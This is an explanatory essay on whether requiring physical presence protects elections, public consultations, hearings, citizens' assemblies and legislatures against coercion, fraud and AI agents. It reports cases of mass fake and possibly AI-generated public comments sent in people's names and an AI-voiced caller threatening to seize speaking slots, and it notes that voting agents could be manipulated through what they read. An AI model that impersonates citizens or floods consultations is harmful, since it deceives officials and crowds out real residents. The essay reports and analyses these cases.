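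| Way of voting | What the husband can do | What she needs for her own vote to count |
|---|---|---|
| Polling station | Walk her to the door | A minute alone in the booth |
| Post | Watch her fill in the ballot and post it himself | A way to cancel it without his knowledge |
| Estonia's online system | Watch her vote, then keep her identity card | A later chance to vote again |
| Real and decoy credentials | Watch her vote with a decoy | A hidden envelope and a phone he doesn't control |
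| Delegating her vote in the kiosk booth | Search her when she comes out | A political party or other proxy she trusts |

Decoys work well if the husband accepts the first envelope she hands over. She still has to get the real one to a phone he can't see, perhaps a friend's, and vote before the deadline. If he searches her outside the registration office and takes every envelope, she can't vote. For such cases, Merino and colleagues suggest letting her delegate her vote in the booth, for example to a political party, so that she leaves with only decoys. This protects her broad political choice, but she can no longer decide for herself during the campaign.

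If the abuse starts a year after a voter registers, her real credential may already be on a phone that her abuser takes. She can cancel her old credentials by registering again, but only if she can get to the office. Requiring voters to renew more often would help her but inconvenience everyone else. She also has to lie convincingly to someone who knows her well, which is much harder than lying to a stranger who buys votes.

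Estonia has let people vote online since 2005, and the share of voters who do so has grown from 2% to over 50%. They can vote online as often as they like, and only the last vote counts. A paper ballot replaces any online vote, and polling stations stay open after online voting ends. A woman whose husband tells her how to vote can therefore obey him and vote again later, without having to lie about which credential is real.

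But a husband can make her vote just before the online deadline or keep her identity card until the polls close. She then has to reach a polling station without his knowledge, which is almost impossible if she lives with him abroad. According to *VoteAgain* (2020), a design for another re-voting system, re-voting requires the coercer to be absent after the coercion, while decoys require the voter to be free from coercion beforehand and to keep a secret on a device or in her memory.

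In Estonia's 2015 parliamentary election, 176,491 people voted online. Voters replaced 4,593 online votes with later online ones and 162 with paper ballots. These totals don't show how many voters had escaped pressure and how many had changed their minds. The paper figure may be low because coercion is rare or because coerced people can't get away to vote on paper. It also predates 2021, when Estonia began letting online voters replace their votes on election day.

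### Recorded fraud and the cost of a trip

Recorded cases of in-person impersonation are very rare. The law professor Justin Levitt found 31 credible incidents among more than a billion ballots cast in American elections from 2000 to 2014. In Britain, police received 33 allegations of impersonation at polling stations in 2019, when people cast about 58 million votes. Britain has since required photo identification. The Electoral Commission estimated that about 16,000 people, or 0.08% of those who tried to vote at a polling station in the 2024 general election, were turned away and did not return.

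These records don't include impostors who succeed, but impersonating voters is also expensive, risky and harder than buying or stealing postal ballots. To overturn a 905-vote lead at the $240 per visit assumed earlier, a candidate's supporters would need about $217,000 and hundreds of visits, and any of the people they hired could reveal the scheme.

A count based on the conservative Heritage Foundation's database found 143 criminal convictions for postal-ballot fraud over about 20 years, during which Americans cast roughly 250 million postal ballots, but one conviction can involve many ballots. In 2018 a Republican led by 905 votes in a North Carolina congressional district where a campaign operative had paid people to collect postal ballots from voters' homes. The state elections board ordered a new election. Checking the voters' identities would not have helped much, because they were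 real people whose ballots were collected by someone else.

Even a short extra distance to a polling place lowers turnout. The economist Enrico Cantoni compared homes on opposite sides of voting-district boundaries in Massachusetts and Minnesota. People assigned to a polling place about a quarter of a mile farther away cast 2% to 5% fewer ballots. Outside presidential elections, the effect was three times as large in areas with many minority residents as in areas with few.

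If a state abolished postal voting and 3% of its million postal voters stopped voting, it would lose 30,000 votes. At the recorded rate, a million postal ballots produce about 0.6 fraud convictions, so each conviction would have to represent about 52,000 fraudulent ballots to equal that loss. Undetected fraud and family pressure add to the harm, but probably not by that much. The case for abolishing postal voting therefore depends mostly on family pressure, which nobody has measured well, or on a future threat.

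Requiring physical presence would burden some voters much more than others. In a national survey after the 2020 election, 18% of disabled people who voted in person reported difficulties, compared with 5% of those who voted by post. About 2.8 million Americans of voting age live abroad, often far from a consulate. Registering at a kiosk would be easier for them than travelling to every election, because they could reuse their credentials for several years. Merino and colleagues found that printing a credential took at most 19.7 seconds on the slowest equipment they tried, and they think kiosks in remote places could run on batteries.

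### Proof of citizenship

The best-known American proposals for in-person paperwork, the SAVE Act and the SAVE America Act, concern voters' eligibility. Federal law requires people registering to vote to swear that they are citizens, but it doesn't generally require documents to prove it. The bills would require papers such as a passport or birth certificate, and people who register by post would generally have to show them at an election office.

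In July 2026, Reed described the bill's prospects as poor in *Trump's SAVE America Act faces steep odds in Congress*. In August, Senate Republicans ended an overnight standoff without passing it and postponed the fight until September, according to Scripps News' *Trump push fails to deliver Senate vote on SAVE America Act* (2026). It doesn't appear to have become law since.

Supporters argue that an oath is a weak check, that every illegal vote cancels a legal one, and that officials find few noncitizen voters because they rarely look. An in-person rule would also stop software from registering people in bulk, which would matter more if AI agents began trying to do so.

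Opponents answer that many citizens don't have the required documents. Bacskai (2026) argues this in *New SAVE Act Bills Would Still Block Millions of Americans from Voting*, written for the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for voting rights. By one survey's estimate, 21 million citizens of voting age could not readily produce such documents.

Investigators have also been looking harder for noncitizen voters, with little success so far. In *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters*, Fifield (2026) reports that federal investigators in Minnesota subpoenaed records on about 130 people and had referred one for prosecution by March.

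Kansas tried a milder version from 2013, requiring citizenship documents from new voters but letting them send copies, until a court stopped it in 2016. The rule blocked about 31,000 applicants. The state could identify at most 39 noncitizens who had registered over 19 years. Even if the true number had been 100 times higher, the rule would have blocked about eight applicants for every noncitizen who had registered. Almost all of those blocked seem to have been citizens.

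A state worried about AI agents could require applicants to appear in person only when their details don't match its records, without checking citizenship. Federal law already has a similar rule, under which many first-time voters who registered by post without a matching identification number must show identification when they first vote or send a copy with their postal ballot. A state could require those who send a copy to show the original in person, and most other voters would notice no change.

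## Hearings, consultations and assemblies

Councils, regulators and parliaments find out what people want between elections by listening to them, and they have limited time for it. An AI agent that sends a regulator thousands of letters uses up officials' attention and may persuade them that the public holds views it doesn't, even though the agent takes no money and casts no vote. Officials also need participants to give their own judgment, and a clerk at the door can't check whether they do.

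### Comments that nobody wrote

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Arbel (2021).

About 8.5 million of the net neutrality comments sent to the FCC came from a campaign by broadband companies against the rules, and a single college student in California who wanted to keep the rules apparently submitted another 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The companies had paid marketing firms to sign up real supporters by offering prizes, but most of the firms invented people's consent. Investigators also found half a million fake letters to Congress, according to CircleID's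 *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021).

In 2017, years before ChatGPT, the data scientist Jeff Kao spotted about 1.3 million comments in the US Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality consultation that somebody had produced from one template. He could identify them because they differed only in their synonyms. A language model can write each comment from scratch, so an investigator today might find no template.

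In 2025, Southern California's air regulator proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Its agenda items usually attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails of opposition. A consultant had organized them through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

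Agency staff became suspicious after examining the language and metadata of the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Several emails in different people's names came from one CiviClick address, and another thanked the agency's director for opposing the agency's rule. Staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails (Takemura, *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*).

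Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorized letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive denies that the company used AI in this campaign. The case shows that somebody sent letters in the names of people who hadn't agreed to them, but it is weak evidence about AI. It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote, because a federal prosecutor had threatened the board with a legal challenge, and about 250 people joined the meeting in person or online to argue both sides.

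Two smaller cases are similar. Takemura reports that ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area told a newspaper in 2026 that they had not sent the comments opposing air-quality rules that were submitted in their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders hadn't written them.

AI-written comments don't seem to have spread to every consultation. For *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute ran 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings through an AI detector, which classed 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The institute had Claude write the post about these results. Both proceedings were technical and attracted mainly companies and trade groups, which have little reason to fake public support, and the detector may have missed some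 AI text.

#### Letters to legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether politicians could tell AI-written emails from human ones. They sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 American state legislators, each supposedly from a constituent. Students wrote half and a language model wrote the rest. The AI-written emails received only 2 percent fewer replies, according to *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2023).

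A reply doesn't prove that the legislator believed the email or changed a vote, since many offices answer everybody politely. Each legislator received only four or five of these emails, too few for their volume to arouse suspicion, and the researchers used a model far weaker than today's. Phoning is a better way for a legislator to check whether a constituent exists than studying the email's prose.

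#### What the new laws cover

California's governor signed SB 1159 in September 2026. The law excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in the state's open-meeting, public-records and rulemaking laws, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a person took part.

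Two civil-liberties groups opposed the bill because they thought it put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). They have a point about fraud, because the ban on pretending applies only to AI and wouldn't reach a campaign that used ordinary mail-merge software to put real people's names on letters. If CiviClick's chief executive is right about how his company worked, the ban wouldn't have covered the case that helped inspire it.

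The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would help federal agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments. Its drafters call mass comments a vital part of the process, so agencies would have to distinguish a campaign in which 20,000 people each clicked "send" from one that only used their names.

A regulator could estimate the share of false letters without making anybody travel. If it phoned randomly chosen senders until 100 had answered, its estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, provided that people who don't answer resemble those who do. If 20,000 people had to hand in their letters at a counter, at five minutes each, one clerk would need more than 1,600 hours. The air regulator is considering a secure portal and a check that every commenter is human.

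### Who speaks at a public hearing

Speaking time at a hearing is even scarcer than officials' reading time. Austin's city council offers ten speaking slots of up to three minutes at each meeting. In November 2024 a caller told the council that his group would use AI software to sign people up for public comment and "take all the spots going forward", according to KVUE, a local television station. Government Technology's *Austin Responds to Inflammatory AI-Generated Public Comment* reports that the voice on the call, which made racist remarks, was AI-generated and said so at the end. KVUE thought it was unclear whether the voice was AI-generated.

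A lottery for speaking slots doesn't keep agents from crowding out residents unless the council also checks who enters. The City of Boulder's *Content-neutral changes aim to address meeting disruptions* describes a system that picks 20 speakers at random and gives each up to two minutes. Suppose 50 residents enter such a draw online and an agent adds 500 invented names. On average, the invented names would take 18 of the 20 slots, and residents would lose those slots even if no one showed up to speak. If the council drew names only from people already in the room, the invented names couldn't be picked.

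Many cities had stopped taking remote comments because of abusive callers before AI became the main worry. At a March 2024 meeting in Emeryville, California, every remote commenter was a racist troll, SFist (2024) reports. San Francisco had already ended call-in comment by then. However, Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, found that most Californian city halls considered remote comment feasible and a net benefit.

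Since July 1, 2026, California councils in places with at least 30,000 people have had to let the public attend by phone or video, according to the law firm AALRR's *SB 707 Expands and Modernizes Open Meeting and Teleconferencing Requirements*. Remote speakers must get as much time as people in the room, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The City of San Pablo (2025) had planned to keep its suspension of remote comment until the day before the requirement took effect. Within three months of the requirement taking effect, the state also decided that an AI caller isn't a member of the public. Councils may use software to detect AI callers, but it may miss a person reading a model's words aloud because the voice is human.

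#### What happened when cities ended remote comment

Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 Californian cities and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. Of these cities, 96 had offered live remote comment, and 61 of those returned to in-person comment only, at different times between 2021 and 2024. The researchers could therefore compare cities that had just ended remote comment with cities that hadn't yet.

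Ending remote comment reduced the number of speakers but didn't clearly change who they were, apart from some shift in their ages, partly because the speakers were already unrepresentative. Only about one registered voter in 1,000 speaks at a council meeting in a given year.

| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 48% | 53% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 62% | 46% |
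| Homeowners | 74% | 70% |

Other studies of the pandemic years reached similar conclusions. *Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2021) found that speakers at online meetings were just as unrepresentative and opposed to new housing as those at earlier in-person meetings. Researchers at the University of Maryland analyzed 955 testimonies on environmental bills in 2021, when the state's legislature held all its hearings online, and concluded that lawmakers still weren't hearing from a representative public.

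These studies weaken but don't refute the usual argument against in-person hearings, that they make the speakers less representative. Voter records don't show who is disabled, works nights or looks after small children, and these people find it hardest to make the trip, so a city could lose most of its disabled speakers without the researchers noticing.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, often about 100, who spend several weekends hearing evidence and then make recommendations. The organizers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population. Choosing by lot also protects an assembly against Sybil attacks, in which someone poses as many people, because nobody can volunteer.

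Inviting people by post protects an assembly less than it appears to, because most people decline. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, sent letters to 30,000 addresses. Only 1,748 people, or 5.8%, said they were willing to take part, and the organizers chose 110 of them to match the population on traits such as age and education. If one person or group had controlled 300 of the addresses and accepted every invitation, it would have received 1% of the letters but made up about 15% of the volunteers, and could have expected around 16 seats.

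If an assembly meets in person, a party trying to take 16 seats has to send 16 people for several weekends, in the right mix of ages and backgrounds. Online, it might need only software that can hold a conversation and show a face. Organizers could also send somebody to check each chosen address, which would take much less effort than checking a whole electorate.

Requiring physical presence doesn't reveal whether an assembly's members were chosen at random. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly discovered that a recruiter for its polling company had found seven replacement members through friends and acquaintances instead of by random selection. All seven were real people who had already attended a weekend of the assembly.

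The evidence on whether people deliberate better in person is thin. In 2003 the political scientists Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar had about 340 Americans discuss foreign policy in person over a weekend, while about 280 others did so online, by microphone, over several weeks. Both groups learned about the subject and changed their views in similar directions, but the changes were smaller online. Because the schedules also differed, the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from meeting in person. It also predates capable chatbots, which a member joining from home today can consult throughout.

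### What it means for a legislator to be present

A parliament's members are known, so there is no need to check whether they are human or have voted twice. Courts have instead had to decide whether members who are not physically present can vote or count toward the quorum, the minimum number who must take part before a body can act. The US Constitution sets the quorum in each house of Congress at a majority of its members.

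In *United States v. Ballin* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a House rule that counted members toward a quorum if they were in the chamber, even if they refused to vote. In the vote at issue, 138 members voted and another 74 were present but silent. In *Christoffel v. United States* (1949), the Court overturned a man's conviction for lying to a House committee because the jury had not been required to find that a quorum was physically in the room when he testified.

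During the pandemic, the U.S. House let absent members vote through colleagues, who could each carry up to ten proxies and had to follow each absent member's exact instructions. In December 2022 the House passed a large spending law with 201 members voting in person and 226 by proxy. It ended proxy voting the next month. Texas challenged the law in court, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the House had lacked a quorum because the Constitution requires physical presence. A divided appeals court reversed the ruling in August 2025, holding that the quorum clause contains no such requirement.

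In 2018, Spain's Constitutional Court ruled that a candidate for president of Catalonia had to appear in the parliament's chamber. Carles Puigdemont, who had fled to Belgium, wanted the Catalan parliament to elect him while he took part by video or through another member.

American legislators who voted by proxy still decided how their votes were cast, but they gave up the chance to hear the debate and change their minds at the last moment. How much that matters depends on how often debates change minds, which party discipline makes rare in most parliaments. The case for physical presence is stronger in committees, where members question witnesses and bargain over the wording of a bill.

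Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, goes much further than proxies and proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on each bill according to its owner's preferences. The owner could step in at any time and decide how much freedom the agent has. Lavi admits that somebody could manipulate the agents through the information they read, and worries most that those in power would never allow such a system. The agents could also vote for years without a person considering any particular bill, whereas House members had to instruct their proxies on each vote.

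### A hundred people reading from one model

An in-person check can work perfectly at a hearing where nobody deliberates. For example, a clerk might check a hundred residents at the door of a hearing on a new housing estate and confirm that they are all human, that nobody has come in twice, and that they all live in the town. Each resident could then read out a speech written by the same AI model without having thought about the estate.

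Unlike hired or coerced people, these residents may have come freely and may each control their own slot. They have handed over only their judgment, so a clerk who checks all five facts, from humanness to control, would find nothing wrong.

The loss is easiest to see if the council treats the speakers as a sample of opinion. Let n be the number of speakers and r the correlation between any two speakers' opinions that comes from their shared source. The hundred speakers then tell the council as much as

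n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent speakers would.

| Correlation between speakers | Independent speakers that 100 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

A council can lose most of the information in public testimony even if speakers don't read identical scripts. If many residents ask the same model what to think and its answers shift their views enough to produce a correlation of 0.1, a hundred speakers give the council only about as much information as nine independent ones. Relying on the same model can also remove a group's advantage over individuals on factual questions. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all repeat one model that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time.

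#### The echoborg experiments

In 2015, the psychologists Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, at the London School of Economics, ran three studies that bear on whether people would notice someone speaking a chatbot's words. Participants talked in person with what the researchers called an echoborg, someone who wears a hidden earpiece and repeats aloud whatever a chatbot produces.

An echoborg is a person who speaks a chatbot's words. In one study, participants had to decide whether they were dealing with a chatbot. Using an echoborg didn't improve the chatbot's chance of passing as a person, although participants rated it as more humanlike than they did when they read its words on a screen. In another study, researchers told participants that they might be dealing with either a real chatbot or a person pretending to be one, and those who met an echoborg were more likely to think that the person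 was pretending. In the last study, nobody mentioned chatbots to the participants, and the vast majority of those who met an echoborg didn't sense anything robotic, unlike those who typed to the same software.

People failed to suspect the chatbots of 2015 even though the chatbots often gave irrelevant answers, and a modern model would give them much less to notice. But the participants were having casual conversations with strangers and had no reason to be on their guard. A councillor who has known a resident for ten years might well notice a sudden change of style. The first study also suggests that a listener who knows about the possibility judges mainly by the words, which would have helped more in 2015 than it does now.

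A resident could buy an AI-written speech and deliver it in person the same day, without an earpiece. According to RICS, the surveyors' professional body, a British service called Objector, launched at the end of 2025, writes objections to building plans for £45, including speeches for planning committees.

#### Scripts people have thought about

Unions, churches and trade associations were giving members talking points and driving them to hearings long before AI, and few people think that this makes the hearings worthless. A resident who thinks hard about the estate and then asks a model to put her view into good English has deliberated, and SB 1159 rightly allows her to do it. The hundred residents in the example are different because the model supplied the opinion as well as the wording. The council can also see that twenty union members in matching T-shirts are one campaign, but it can't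 see the common source of a hundred speeches that a model has written to share no sentence.

In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had participants write public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education, and the assisted comments were rated higher for quality. But it didn't improve people's understanding of the policy, which still depended mostly on their education. Officials can therefore no longer treat a clear, well-argued comment as evidence that its author knows what the rule would do.

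### What attendance still achieves

Even if all this is true, defenders of in-person hearings can make a good case for them, because a hearing limits the number of comments. If the student who filed 7.7 million comments on net neutrality had needed someone to speak each one for two minutes, the hearing would have lasted 29 years without a break. An organizer who wants a hundred residents to read from scripts still has to find a hundred residents.

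Attendance also lets officials question speakers. A councillor can ask a resident what the last flood did to her cellar, and she can answer truthfully only if she has a cellar and remembers the flood. An AI model could feed her an invented answer through an earpiece, but neighbours in the room might recognise it as false. This check works only if officials ask questions, and many councils hear public comments in silence. California's open-meeting law generally limits councillors to brief replies on matters that aren't on the agenda. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) found that in every city it covered, the public had a smaller share of the speaking time than of the speakers. In Jersey City, the public made up 41% of the speakers but had 17% of the speaking time at the median meeting.

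Attending in person takes time, and a person who gives up an evening probably cares about the subject. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, told Planning Magazine that public engagement relies on some friction, and that AI can reduce the effort to zero. When officials receive 20,000 emails, they can't tell whether the senders feel strongly or a campaign produced the emails with little effort.

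Critics answer that time is a poor measure of how much people care, because some have far more of it than others. A Californian council meeting lasts three hours on average. A retired homeowner can easily spare that time, while a single parent may have to pay a babysitter $60, and a lobbyist is paid to be there. The age gap in Martin and Venugopal's data is what one would expect if attendance depended on spare time. A council with a strict in-person rule might keep out every bot and still hear mostly from people who have the evening free.

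Both sides seem to be right, but about different uses of a hearing. Requiring people to attend in person works well for sharing out speaking slots, because it stops one party from taking them all, and for learning facts that only residents know. It works poorly for measuring opinion, because speakers were not a fair sample even before AI. A council that wants to know what residents think would do better to choose some by lot and pay for their childcare. It could still take comments by phone and in writing, and consider their arguments without counting the comments.

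Assembly members chosen by lot can still read out a model's words, but they have more reason to think for themselves because they spend several weekends talking in small groups with the same people, answering objections and explaining any change of mind. Organizers can ask members to leave their phones outside, which would be hard to enforce at a public hearing and impossible online. Organizers can't stop members from asking a model overnight what to say the next day, and some members would come back better informed.
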